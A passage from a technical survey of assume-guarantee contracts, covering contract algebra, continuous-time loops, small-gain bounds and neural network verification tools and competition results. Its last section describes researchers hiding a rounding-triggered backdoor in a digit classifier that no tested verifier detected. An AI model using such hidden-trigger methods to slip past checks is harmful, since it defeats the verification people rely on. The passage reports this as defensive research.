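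Kastenbaum and colleagues proved in Coq, a program that checks proofs, that the formulas for refinement, conjunction and composition match their general definitions. (The formula for conjunction printed in their paper has "and" and "or" the wrong way round, but the checked code is correct.)

Conjunction and merge both combine several contracts for the same component or system. Benveniste and colleagues describe a control unit and a monitoring unit that can fail independently. One contract assumes that the control unit works and guarantees the correct output. The other assumes that the monitoring unit works and guarantees that a dangerous output never occurs. Their conjunction assumes only that at least one unit works, and each guarantee applies when its own assumption holds. A merge would assume that both units work, so it would say nothing about a system with a single fault, which is the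 case the monitoring unit is for. (ScenicProver adds a "weak merge" for contracts that hold with a probability.)

The quotient C₁ / C₂ specifies a missing component with the weakest contract whose composition with C₂ refines C₁. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) stated that no quotient existed for assume-guarantee contracts, but Incer and three co-authors published a formula for it in 2018.

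Suppose the braking system has its system contract and its controller, but no sensor yet. The quotient, once simplified, assumes r ≤ 5 and guarantees |m − d| ≤ 3, so the designer could buy a cheaper sensor than the one above. The quotient is still stricter than safety requires. A sensor accurate only up to 40 metres would be just as safe, since the system guarantees nothing about larger distances, but the quotient excludes it because it would violate the controller's assumption. A better contract for the controller would assume accurate readings only when d ≤ 40.

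Incer, Badithela and colleagues use the quotient to find how reliable a car's object detector must be at a pedestrian crossing. The system contract requires the car to behave safely with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10. If the detector recognises a fraction p ≥ 0.6 of pedestrians, the controller guarantees safe behaviour with probability at least 1.58p − 0.622. The quotient therefore requires p to be at least 1.02 − 0.063d, with a minimum of 0.6. At distance 1, the detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians. The detector's developers can test for this without knowing the controller.

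### When no environment is valid

Now suppose the sensor guarantees an error of at most 4 metres instead of 2. A reading that is 3.5 metres off satisfies the sensor's guarantee but violates the controller's assumption. The environment can't prevent such readings, since it controls the rain and the obstacle but not the sensor's error. Once m is eliminated, the system contract's assumption is therefore "false".

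If no environment can satisfy a contract's assumption, every component implements that contract, including a controller that never brakes, and every contract refines it. A proof that the system meets such a contract is valid but doesn't show that the system is safe. Benveniste and colleagues therefore define two contracts as compatible if their composition has at least one valid environment.

Consistency is the corresponding condition on implementations. Two contracts are consistent if some component can implement their conjunction. Suppose one contract requires full braking whenever an obstacle is within 40 metres, and another forbids it whenever a car is within 5 metres behind. No controller can satisfy both when the two situations occur together, and it can't prevent that because it doesn't control its inputs. The composition operator that Kastenbaum and colleagues verified does not check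 for either problem, so a designer who uses it must check separately.

Circular assumptions can also leave a composition without a valid environment. In the copying example, one component assumes that d is always 0 and guarantees that c is always 0, and the other does the reverse. The formula gives the guarantee "c is always 0 if and only if d is always 0" and the assumption "c is always 0 or d is always 0". This avoids the false conclusion of the unsound circular rule, because the trace on which both outputs are 1 violates the assumption. But the components produce both c and d, so no outside environment can make the assumption true. Replacing each assumption with the one-step delay from the earlier proof, written into the guarantee, fixes this.

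### Hiding internal variables

A system contract should not mention signals that only the components exchange. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone remove a variable p from a contract (A, G) as follows:

(∀p A, ∃p G)

The new assumption is that A holds for every value of p, and the new guarantee is only that G holds for some value of p. Any implementation of the old contract that does not use p also implements the new one.

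The order of composition and hiding matters. In the braking example, hiding m after composition gave a useful contract. If the designer instead hides m in each contract first, the sensor guarantees only that some number lies within 2 metres of the true distance, which is always true. The controller then assumes that every number lies within 3 metres of the true distance, which is impossible, so the composition has no valid environment.

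Hiding a variable may be hard or impossible to automate, even when it is done in the right order. For linear inequalities over the real numbers, an algorithm can always remove the variable exactly. But if the hidden variables are whole numbers and the guarantee is a polynomial equation, the algorithm must determine whether the equation has a solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations. Similarly, Kastenbaum and colleagues note that refinement is decidable only if a program can always decide whether one condition implies another.

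### What tools can compute

Older tools such as OCRA and AGREE check whether a designer's contracts refine a system contract. Pacti, an open-source Python package, calculates the system contract or the contract of a missing component. The journal paper on Pacti appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in 2025.

Contracts in the original version of Pacti are lists of linear inequalities. Assumptions may mention only inputs, and guarantees only inputs and outputs. To remove an internal variable, Pacti strengthens the assumption and weakens the guarantee. For example, if two buffers are connected in series, the first might assume i ≤ 2 and guarantee o ≤ i, while the second assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. Pacti replaces the assumption o ≤ 1 with i ≤ 1, which implies o ≤ 1 because the first buffer guarantees o ≤ i. It returns a contract that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′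 ≤ i.

Pacti reports an error if it finds no such replacement. In one case study, Incer and colleagues connected two binary adders and learned that the first could overflow. The sum of 3.875 and 7.75 is 11.625, but the result had only three bits for its whole part, so it had to stay below 8. Pacti also does not compose two components if each drives the other's inputs and both make assumptions about those inputs, which rules out the circular contracts of many control loops.

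The calculated bounds can be pessimistic, because each contract allows for its own worst case and the worst cases may never occur together. For a small digital filter, Pacti calculated a maximum error of 0.769, but the largest error found by trying every input was 0.688. The 2023 version of Pacti does not check whether a component implements its contract, so it supports the second premise of the safety argument but not the first.

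Linear inequalities also can't express order in time, or an if-then condition such as "if d ≤ 40, brake". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that can express both. In GR(1), assumptions and guarantees consist of conditions that must hold at the start, at every step, or infinitely often. Each condition may refer to variables a fixed number of steps ahead. To hide a variable, the method makes a copy of it for each of those steps and passes the resulting finite formula to a solver, one condition at a time.

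The result is sound but not always exact, and sometimes no exact result can be written in GR(1). One example is the requirement that if p holds infinitely often, then p and s hold together infinitely often. For this to be true for every possible sequence of values of p, s must hold at every step from some point on. Otherwise s fails infinitely often, and p could hold at only those steps. GR(1) can't express "from some point on".

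When Narter and colleagues tested the method on an emergency-braking system, composing the contracts produced an assumption that appears in neither the supervisor's contract nor the vehicle's. With no warning active, the supervisor may command less than 2 metres per second when the obstacle is between 15 and 20 metres away, but the vehicle accepts no moving command below 2 metres per second. The composed contract therefore assumes that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever no warning is active. Warnings are active only at 15 metres or less, so this assumption excludes every distance between 15 and 20 metres. A car approaching a stationary obstacle can't skip that range, because by the computed bounds a car 20 metres away is still at least 15.5 metres away one second later. One of the component contracts therefore needs changing to cover such a car.

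All the compositions and the quotient in this case study took a median of 0.93 seconds. Composing a chain of eight components, each able to shift a signal by up to half a unit, took 2.77 seconds. Each component accepted values from 0 to 100, but the composed contract accepted only 3.5 to 96.5, so assumptions can tighten as a system grows.

Running time depends mostly on the number and type of hidden variables. In one family of test problems with true-or-false variables, hiding two took 0.06 seconds, hiding six took 27 seconds, and hiding eight exceeded the 600-second limit. Hiding up to eight real-valued variables took less than 0.8 seconds. An exact method based on automata was faster with many hidden variables, taking 7.8 seconds for seven, compared with 137 for the new method. But the automata method was slower with "infinitely often" conditions, taking 62 seconds for five and more than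 300 for six, while the new method took at most 0.36 seconds for up to eight.

Narter and colleagues found no unsound results on 8,000 small random problems. In the nontrivial cases, the guarantees were exact 78.6% of the time, but the assumptions only 35.3%. The inexact assumptions were stronger than necessary, so the tool may reject environments in which the system would be safe. Most of the inexact assumptions came from random specifications that contradict themselves on some traces. Without those specifications, 89.7% of the assumptions were exact.

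## Contracts between components with continuous dynamics

The proof that two delayed copying processes output 0 forever uses induction over time steps, but an aircraft moves continuously. When two continuously changing components rely on each other, showing that neither can be the first to break its contract is not enough, because there may be no first moment of failure. For example, if x = t², the condition "x = 0" holds at time 0 and fails at every later time, so there is no first time at which it fails.

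### Weak and strong satisfaction

In *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021) consider contracts that pair an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its state and outputs. They distinguish two ways of satisfying such a contract.

- Weak satisfaction: for every time t, if the inputs satisfy the assumption up to t, the state and outputs satisfy the guarantee up to t.
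- Strong satisfaction: in addition, the outputs satisfy the guarantee up to t + δ, for some δ > 0. The initial output must also satisfy it, whatever the other components do.

The value of δ may vary between trajectories and over time. It plays the role of the single step in Abadi and Lamport's stronger contracts.

Even the weak form is stricter than a saturated contract. In the sensor example, heavy rain would excuse only the readings from the moment the rain becomes too heavy onward.

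Weak satisfaction is enough if the connections between components contain no feedback loops, because the assumptions can then be discharged one after another.

### A loop in which the weak form fails

Saoud and colleagues give a counterexample for loops. A component has input w and state x, which is also its output. It starts at x = 0 and obeys

x′ = √w

where x′ is the rate of change of x. Its contract assumes that w is always 0 and guarantees that x is always 0. The component satisfies this contract weakly, because x can't move while w is 0.

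If the output is connected to the input, so that w = x, the guarantee implies the assumption, but x need not stay at 0. The function x = t²/4 also solves x′ = √x, since both sides equal t/2, and it leaves 0 immediately. The component does not satisfy its contract strongly, because if w starts to rise just after time t, so does x, and no δ is small enough.

The circular argument becomes sound if at least one component in every cycle satisfies its contract strongly and the others satisfy theirs weakly. To prove this, suppose that the longest period from time 0 in which all the guarantees hold ends at time T. If the guarantees still hold at T, the strong component's guarantee holds until T + δ. The guarantees of the other components in the cycle then hold until T + δ too, which contradicts the assumption that the period ends at T.

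This proof works only if the guarantees hold at T, because the extensions may shrink, and extensions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on never get past one second. Saoud and colleagues therefore require that a guarantee that has held at every moment before T also holds at T. For a continuous signal y, |y| ≤ 1 meets this requirement, but |y| < 1 does not. Suppose a component copies its input instantly, and its contract assumes and guarantees values strictly between −1 and 1. It satisfies the contract strongly, because a continuous signal inside those limits stays inside a little longer. But if its output is connected to its input, any continuous signal that starts at 0 is possible, including y = t, which violates the guarantee when it reaches 1 after one second.

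A designer can obtain strong satisfaction by adding a delay, or by sampling the output and holding each sample until the next. Digital controllers sample anyway. In *Contract-based Design of Symbolic Controllers for Safety in Distributed Multiperiodic Sampled-Data Systems*, Saoud, Girard and Fribourg design safety controllers for components with different sampling periods.

Another way is to leave a margin. A component satisfies the original contract strongly if its initial output satisfies the guarantee and it keeps the guarantee even when its inputs exceed the assumption by some small amount ε, because continuous inputs take time to cross the margin. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) shows that a single δ works at all times if the inputs are uniformly continuous, which rules out ever-faster changes.

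For example, if the equation is instead x′ = √w − x, again starting at 0, then x stays between 0 and 2 as long as w stays between 0 and 4, because x falls whenever it is above √w. In the loop, the contract assumes x is at most 4 and guarantees it is at most 2, which leaves a margin of 2. The same argument works with an assumed bound of a² and a guaranteed bound of a for any a > 1, so x never exceeds 1. This bound is tight, since one solution of the loop approaches 1.

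### When the weak form is enough

The first counterexample depends on the square root, which is not Lipschitz because its slope is infinite at 0. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough, even in loops, if the dynamics and output functions are Lipschitz, the contracts only require signals to stay in fixed sets, and the sets for the inputs are closed and bounded.

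The proof uses a continuous version of the inductive invariant. Under these conditions, a component weakly satisfies its contract if and only if there is a closed set of states that contains the initial states, lies within the guarantee, and that the state cannot leave. The state cannot leave the set if, at every point on the boundary, every input that the assumption permits moves it inwards or along the boundary. Together, the components' sets form an invariant for the whole system.

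Two adjoining rooms that exchange heat make a simple example:

x₁′ = a₁(x₂ − x₁), x₂′ = a₂(x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the temperatures, and a₁ and a₂ are positive constants. Suppose both rooms start between 0 and 20 degrees, and each room's contract assumes that the other stays in that range. A room at 20 degrees can't warm up, because its neighbour is no warmer, and a room at 0 degrees can't cool down, because its neighbour is no colder. Both therefore stay in the range.

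A guarantee may cover only a finite time because the solution may not exist beyond it. For example, if x′ = x² and x starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second. The guarantee "x ≥ 1" holds for as long as the solution exists, but it doesn't specify how long that is.

### Bounds as parameters

The contracts so far have fixed bounds, which a designer must choose for the worst case. Al Khatib and Zamani (2020), in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*, note that such contracts give coarse guarantees. Kim, Arcak and Seshia proposed parametric contracts as an alternative in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. A parametric contract includes a function λ such that, for every p, if the input satisfies the assumption with bound p, the output satisfies the guarantee with bound λ(p).

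Suppose two components satisfy

|x₁| ≤ 0.5|x₂| + 1 and |x₂| ≤ 0.8|x₁| + 1

where |x₁| and |x₂| stand for the largest magnitudes up to any given time. If |x₂| is at most 100, the first inequality gives |x₁| ≤ 51, and the second then gives |x₂| ≤ 41.8. The next round gives 21.9 and 18.52. The bounds converge to 2.5 and 3, where they reproduce themselves: 0.5 · 3 + 1 = 2.5 and 0.8 · 2.5 + 1 = 3.

The factors 0.5 and 0.8 are the gains of the components, and their product, 0.4, is the loop gain. Each round multiplies the distance from the final bounds by 0.4, so the bounds converge to the same values from any finite starting bound. The small-gain theorem, a classical result of control theory, requires the loop gain to be less than 1. With a loop gain of 1 or more, no finite bound follows from the inequalities. For example, if the gains were 2 and 0.5, substituting one inequality into the other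 would give |x₁| ≤ |x₁| + 3, which every number satisfies.

Three or more components can lack a common bound even when the gains around every cycle multiply to less than 1. If each of three components satisfies |xᵢ| ≤ 0.6|xⱼ| + 0.6|xₖ| + 1, where j and k are the other two, every cycle has a gain of at most 0.36, but a common bound X would have to satisfy X ≥ 1.2X + 1, which no positive number does. With 0.4 in place of 0.6, the common bound is 5. Al Khatib and Zamani give a condition for any number of components that accounts for the combined effects of several components on one.

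### The first bound and the initial values

The calculation above assumed that |x₂| is at most 100, and an initial bound like this needs justification. In *Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition*, Kim (2019) requires, as a condition of the theorem, that one component's assumption about the other holds for some parameter. In the classical theorem, the signals are finite up to any given time, so some finite bound always exists. Saoud and colleagues object that Kim, Arcak and Seshia's condition breaks the circularity from outside, when circularity is arguably the main difficulty.

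Their own version uses the initial value instead. For a single component connected to itself, with gain γ < 1 and constant β, they require

|x(0)| ≤ β/(1 − γ)

and prove that |x| never exceeds the same bound. The proof assumes a slightly larger bound, (β + ε)/(1 − γ), on the input. The component then guarantees a bound that is smaller by exactly ε, and this margin gives strong satisfaction. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the bound β/(1 − γ) follows. Going once around the loop in the example gives γ = 0.4 and β = 1.5, and so the bound 2.5.

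A pair of differential equations shows what happens when the initial values are too large:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + d₁, x₂′ = −x₂ + 0.8x₁ + d₂

The disturbances d₁ and d₂ stay between −1 and 1. The magnitude of x₁ never exceeds the larger of its initial magnitude and 0.5|x₂| + 1, where |x₂| is taken at its largest, and x₂ has a similar bound. The bounds |x₁| ≤ 2.5 and |x₂| ≤ 3 therefore hold if the initial values satisfy them. If x₁ starts at 10 and x₂ at 0, the bounds are 10 and 9.

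### Congestion on two freeway segments

The parameters can also describe how signals behave over time. Kim's thesis applies parametric contracts to two consecutive freeway segments, each with three main links and two on-ramps, in a model that advances in five-minute steps. The upstream segment's demand is the number of vehicles ready to move on, and the downstream segment's supply is the number it has room for. Each on-ramp receives at most 3 vehicles per step, and every link starts with at most 5.

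The upstream contract has a parameter s, the amount by which supply falls short of 10. Under this contract, if supply repeatedly reaches 10 − s, demand repeatedly falls to 0.9s + 4 or less. Under the downstream contract, if demand repeatedly falls to d, supply repeatedly reaches at least 10 − 0.2d. "Repeatedly" means that, for each of the first four steps, the condition holds at that step or one of the next two. An optimisation-based search found no violation of either contract.

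The loop gain is 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18. Demand in the model can't exceed 10, so the shortfall is at most 2 and demand repeatedly falls to 5.8. The next round lowers these figures to 1.16 and about 5.04, and they converge to about 0.98 and 4.88. Demand therefore repeatedly falls to about 4.88 vehicles, and supply repeatedly reaches about 9.02. Kim concludes that congestion is intermittent. However, demand and supply may reach these levels in different steps, so these results alone don't guarantee a moment when supply exceeds demand.

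For such properties, the guarantee must also vary continuously with its parameter, or it may not hold in the limit. Kim gives a sufficient condition for a fragment of temporal logic, based on convex functions.

### Contracts that linear programming can check

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020), Sharf, Besselink and colleagues return to discrete steps but keep real-valued states. Their components are linear, meaning the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and input. The assumptions and guarantees they check by computer are linear inequalities between the values at one step and the next. An assumption might be that a robot stays inside a rectangular field and moves no more than a given distance per step.

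Linear programming finds the largest value of a weighted sum under linear inequalities. To check a guarantee, one asks how far the next step could violate it if the component has kept its contract so far. If the answer is "not at all", and the guarantee holds at the start, induction covers every later step. For example, take the component

x(k + 1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5d(k)

with input d. If x and d are between −1 and 1, the largest possible next value of x is 1 and the smallest is −1, so x stays in that range.

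The method requires that any finite input sequence satisfying the assumption can be continued without violating it. The component's description must also include its initial states, since a guarantee about its output would otherwise be meaningless. The contract does not mention the internal state, so a designer can write one for a sensor before knowing how the sensor works. Sharf and colleagues used the method to prove a safety requirement for two automated vehicles. Their composition operation applies only to components connected in series, so a feedback loop needs one of the earlier arguments. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) extends the approach to checking whether component contracts together refine a system contract.

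*Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) uses linear systems as the assumptions and guarantees in contracts for continuous-time linear systems. Such a contract can specify how an output responds over time, whereas the contracts for invariant sets specify only the set it stays in. *Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, Heidema and colleagues, 2022) compares a component with its contract by simulation, a relation in which one system can match every move of another.

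Optimisation can also determine the bounds. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) does this for weakly coupled linear systems by solving a small problem for each component instead of one large problem. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) computes contracts for a small power grid. The computation required by its method grows linearly with network size if each component has few neighbours.

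### How much the bounds give away

Small-gain bounds can be exact. In the pair of differential equations above, if both disturbances stay at 1, the system settles at the bounds, x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 3. If the sign of one connection changes, so that x₂′ = −x₂ − 0.8x₁ + d₂, the contracts and bounds stay the same because the contracts constrain only magnitudes. But analysing the coupled equations directly shows that, starting from 0, |x₁| can't exceed about 1.15 and |x₂| can't exceed about 1.37. The contracts give bounds more than twice as large because they don't account for each component now counteracting the other.

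The same omission can make a proof impossible. If the gains in this second system were both 2, the loop gain would be 4 and the small-gain condition would fail. Yet the coupled system would be stable, and bounded disturbances would produce bounded states. Failing the small-gain test is therefore not evidence that a system is unsafe.

Kim reduces the conservatism of fixed bounds by letting contracts change during operation. In a traffic network, each part computes contracts in advance for different levels of demand, and a coordinator switches between them only when the parts can make the change safely. Al Khatib and Zamani divide the possible bounds into regions and design a separate controller for each region.

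*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) bases the choice of contracts on resilience, the amount of disturbance a component can tolerate while still meeting its specification. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a single composition rule that covers both step-by-step machines and differential equations. The rule has the same form as Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle. For differential equations, a contract can use a Lyapunov function, a measure of the state that decreases whenever the state is large compared with the input. Capucci and Myers focus on the algebra of such proofs and leave practical tools to future work.

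## Network guarantees that hold on a bounded set of inputs

The components with continuous dynamics have equations short enough to reason about. A trained network's equations contain thousands or millions of weights, and nobody chose those weights to satisfy a contract. For such a network, verification tools can prove a bound on the output that holds for every input in a bounded region.

### The contract for an input region

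Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a safety property for a network f:

x ∈ D ⇒ f(x) ∈ E

The input region D is the assumption, and the output set E is the guarantee. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, D could be a range of distances, angles and speeds, and E could be the outputs that rank "clear of conflict" best. For image classifiers, the best-known contract is local robustness, where D contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε, and E contains the outputs that give the photograph's label.

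A network like TaxiNet has no memory, so the contract applies to each input separately. If an input lies outside D, the contract does not constrain the output for that input, but it still constrains the outputs for inputs in D. In a saturated contract, once the assumption is violated, the guarantee no longer applies to any of the trace. Contracts for several regions combine by conjunction, and the combined assumption is that the input lies in at least one of the regions.

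### Proving a bound for a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z). Suppose the contract has the assumption that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the guarantee that y ≤ 0. In this region x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₂ = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = −2x₂, and otherwise y = −x₁ − x₂. The output therefore ranges from −2 to 0, so the network satisfies the contract.

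Interval arithmetic is the automatic method that needs the least computation. It computes a range for each unit from the ranges of that unit's inputs. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting gives a range of −2 to 1 for y, which is too wide to prove the guarantee. No input reaches the upper bound, because it requires both h₁ = 1, which happens only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0.

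Cutting the range of x₁ into k equal pieces tightens the bound. In a piece that starts at a, h₁ is at most a + 1/k and h₂ is at least a, so y is at most 1/k. With ten pieces we can prove y ≤ 0.1, and with a hundred y ≤ 0.01, but no number of pieces is enough to prove y ≤ 0. If the rest of the system can tolerate y up to 0.1, ten pieces are enough. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting every input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 10^216,000 for TaxiNet's image.

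Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line between the ends of its graph. So h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and subtracting h₂ gives

y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

The right-hand side is at most 0.5, which halves the error without any splitting. (The bound h₁ ≤ x₁ would remove the error completely, since it gives y ≤ −x₂. But to find it, a tool has to look at the separate inputs and not just at the range of x₁ − x₂.)

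A tool can also split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ when that difference is positive and 0 otherwise. The other unit needs no split because the sign of x₁ + x₂ is fixed. In both cases y is a linear formula that is never positive, so the two cases prove the guarantee without approximation. In the worst case, each unit whose sign can vary doubles the number of cases, so the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases.

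Branch and bound combines these ideas. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes it as recursively dividing the problem into subproblems that take little computation to settle. A tool computes linear bounds, splits a subproblem only where the bounds are too loose, and drops it once they prove that the contract holds there. If time runs out first, the tool returns "unknown", which doesn't mean that the contract is false.

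### Regions found by clustering

A verifier needs an input region to check, and it isn't obvious which region to choose. In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed finding regions from labelled data and using the resulting contracts in an assume-guarantee proof of the whole system. They reported that earlier compositional frameworks for cyber-physical systems did not cover neural networks, except for one that searched for failures and could not prove their absence.

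The method groups labelled inputs into clusters until all the inputs in each cluster share a label. Each cluster defines a ball. If a cluster is dense, the network has probably learned to give the same label throughout the ball, including at untested points. This is only a guess, so the verifier Reluplex checks it.

For ACAS Xu, Păsăreanu and colleagues started from 2,662,704 labelled inputs and proved contracts for 177 regions. They proved that the network always gives the correct advisory in 125 of these regions, but only that it never gives specific wrong advisories in the other 52. They also found inputs for which the network advises a strong right turn when the correct answer is "clear of conflict", and the system's developers confirmed these cases.

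One of the contracts guarantees "clear of conflict" for every input within an L1 distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). The five numbers are the network's scaled inputs. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in all five inputs, so one input can differ by the full 0.28 only if the other four keep their values at that point.

An L1 ball of radius r in n dimensions has volume (2r)ⁿ/n!, which here is 0.56⁵/120, or about 0.00046. If the scaling makes each input run from 0 to 1, the region covers about one part in 2,200 of the input space. If each input runs from −1 to 1, the space is 32 times larger and the region covers one part in 70,000. Even 177 non-overlapping regions of this size would cover only 8% of the space under the first scaling and 0.25% under the second. Coverage falls sharply as the number of inputs grows, and with ten inputs between 0 and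 1, a ball of the same radius would cover less than a billionth of the space.

### Joining region contracts to a braking system

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the system proof with a car whose network classifies traffic lights from camera images. The car must stop within three seconds whenever the light is red. A full version of this requirement would apply only near the light. The contract for the braking system and vehicle together is that the speed reaches 0 within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red". The network's contract is the conjunction of the guarantees proved for each region, namely that every image in the region gets the same label as the region's centre.

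If an image of a red light lies in a region with a red centre, the network's contract alone guarantees that the network outputs "red". Given that output, the contract of the brakes and vehicle alone guarantees that the car stops within three seconds.

But the requirement covers every image of a red light, including any outside the proved regions, where the network's contract does not apply. The two contracts therefore imply the requirement only if every red-light image the camera takes lies in a suitable region. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is conditional, and suggest guards that detect inputs outside the regions during operation. A single image in a proved region is enough to stop the car, but the three seconds start from that image. If the first such image arrives one second after the light turns red, the car may take four seconds to stop.

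The weaker contracts, which rule out only specific errors, can also be enough. If the car stops for yellow lights as well as red ones, the network only has to avoid reading red as green. A region where it sometimes reads red as yellow is then still usable, even though the robustness contract does not hold there.

### Cutting a network between its layers

Large networks can exhaust a verifier's memory even when the region is small. Assume-guarantee reasoning offers a way round this, because the layers of a network are themselves components. The basic rule takes the following form when ⟨A, N, G⟩ means that N maps every input in A to an output in G:

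From ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, conclude ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩.

N₁ is the first part of the network, N₂ is the rest, and I is a set of possible values at the cut between them. Data flows only forwards, so the reasoning is never circular. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool built on this rule. CoVeNN chooses where to cut the network and then runs an existing verifier on each part.

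The hard step is finding I, which must be large enough for the first claim to be true and small enough for the second proof to succeed. In the paper's example, two values cross the cut. The verifier first computes ranges that are safe but too loose for the second proof, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. CoVeNN then searches for extreme values that the first part produces and finds −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. The true ranges lie between these, so it tries −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove these ranges, but its failed attempt shows how far each limit must move. The corrected ranges, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, are valid and tight enough to complete the proof.

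Cutting a network can lose the relation between its hidden units, as the two-unit network above shows. The tightest separate ranges at its hidden layer are 0 to 1 for h₁ and 0 to 2 for h₂, which are enough to prove only y ≤ 1 in the last step. Refinement doesn't help, because each unit reaches both of its limits, though not in every combination with the other. The assumption h₁ ≤ h₂ would immediately give y ≤ 0, but CoVeNN's assumptions bound each unit separately.

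Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Of these 140 properties, the verifiers NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved 14 and 11 when run on whole networks. CoVeNN proved 95 when it used NeuralSAT and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN, which the team had not tuned for these networks. It proved 45 when it used NeuralSAT without refining its assumptions. The largest network had 110 layers and about a million units. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while neither verifier proved any when run alone.

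Much of this gain is due to memory limits. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, the verifiers ran out of memory or time on five of the seven networks. On the smallest image classifier, which NeuralSAT could handle by itself, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT each proved 11 properties. Each of the 140 properties concerns small changes to a single given input, so the experiment shows that the proofs can cover larger networks, but not that they can cover larger input regions.

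### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems and hardware of equal cost since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and α,β-CROWN won. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won again among thirteen tools. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished close behind.

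In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
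| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Verification has improved greatly for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 under a time limit of less than two minutes each. These problems cover substantial parts of the input space, unlike the balls from the 2018 proposal. Another set of problems, with two to six inputs, covers the entire state space of several control tasks, and three tools solved every problem in the set.

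The results for images need more careful interpretation. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The moving-camera problems allow movements on the order of 0.01 millimetres, which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers in two microseconds. The vision transformers are much smaller than those in practical use and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use mostly two-valued weights.

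Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate as the input regions grow. Ladner and colleagues report results for two such networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale per pixel classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For the network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

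### When computers round

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while evaluating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a unit that computes such a sum and made the network misclassify images for certain results. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested failed to detect a backdoor triggered by precision. All ten also failed to detect the hardest backdoor triggered by the order of operations, although none of the eight test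 environments activated it.

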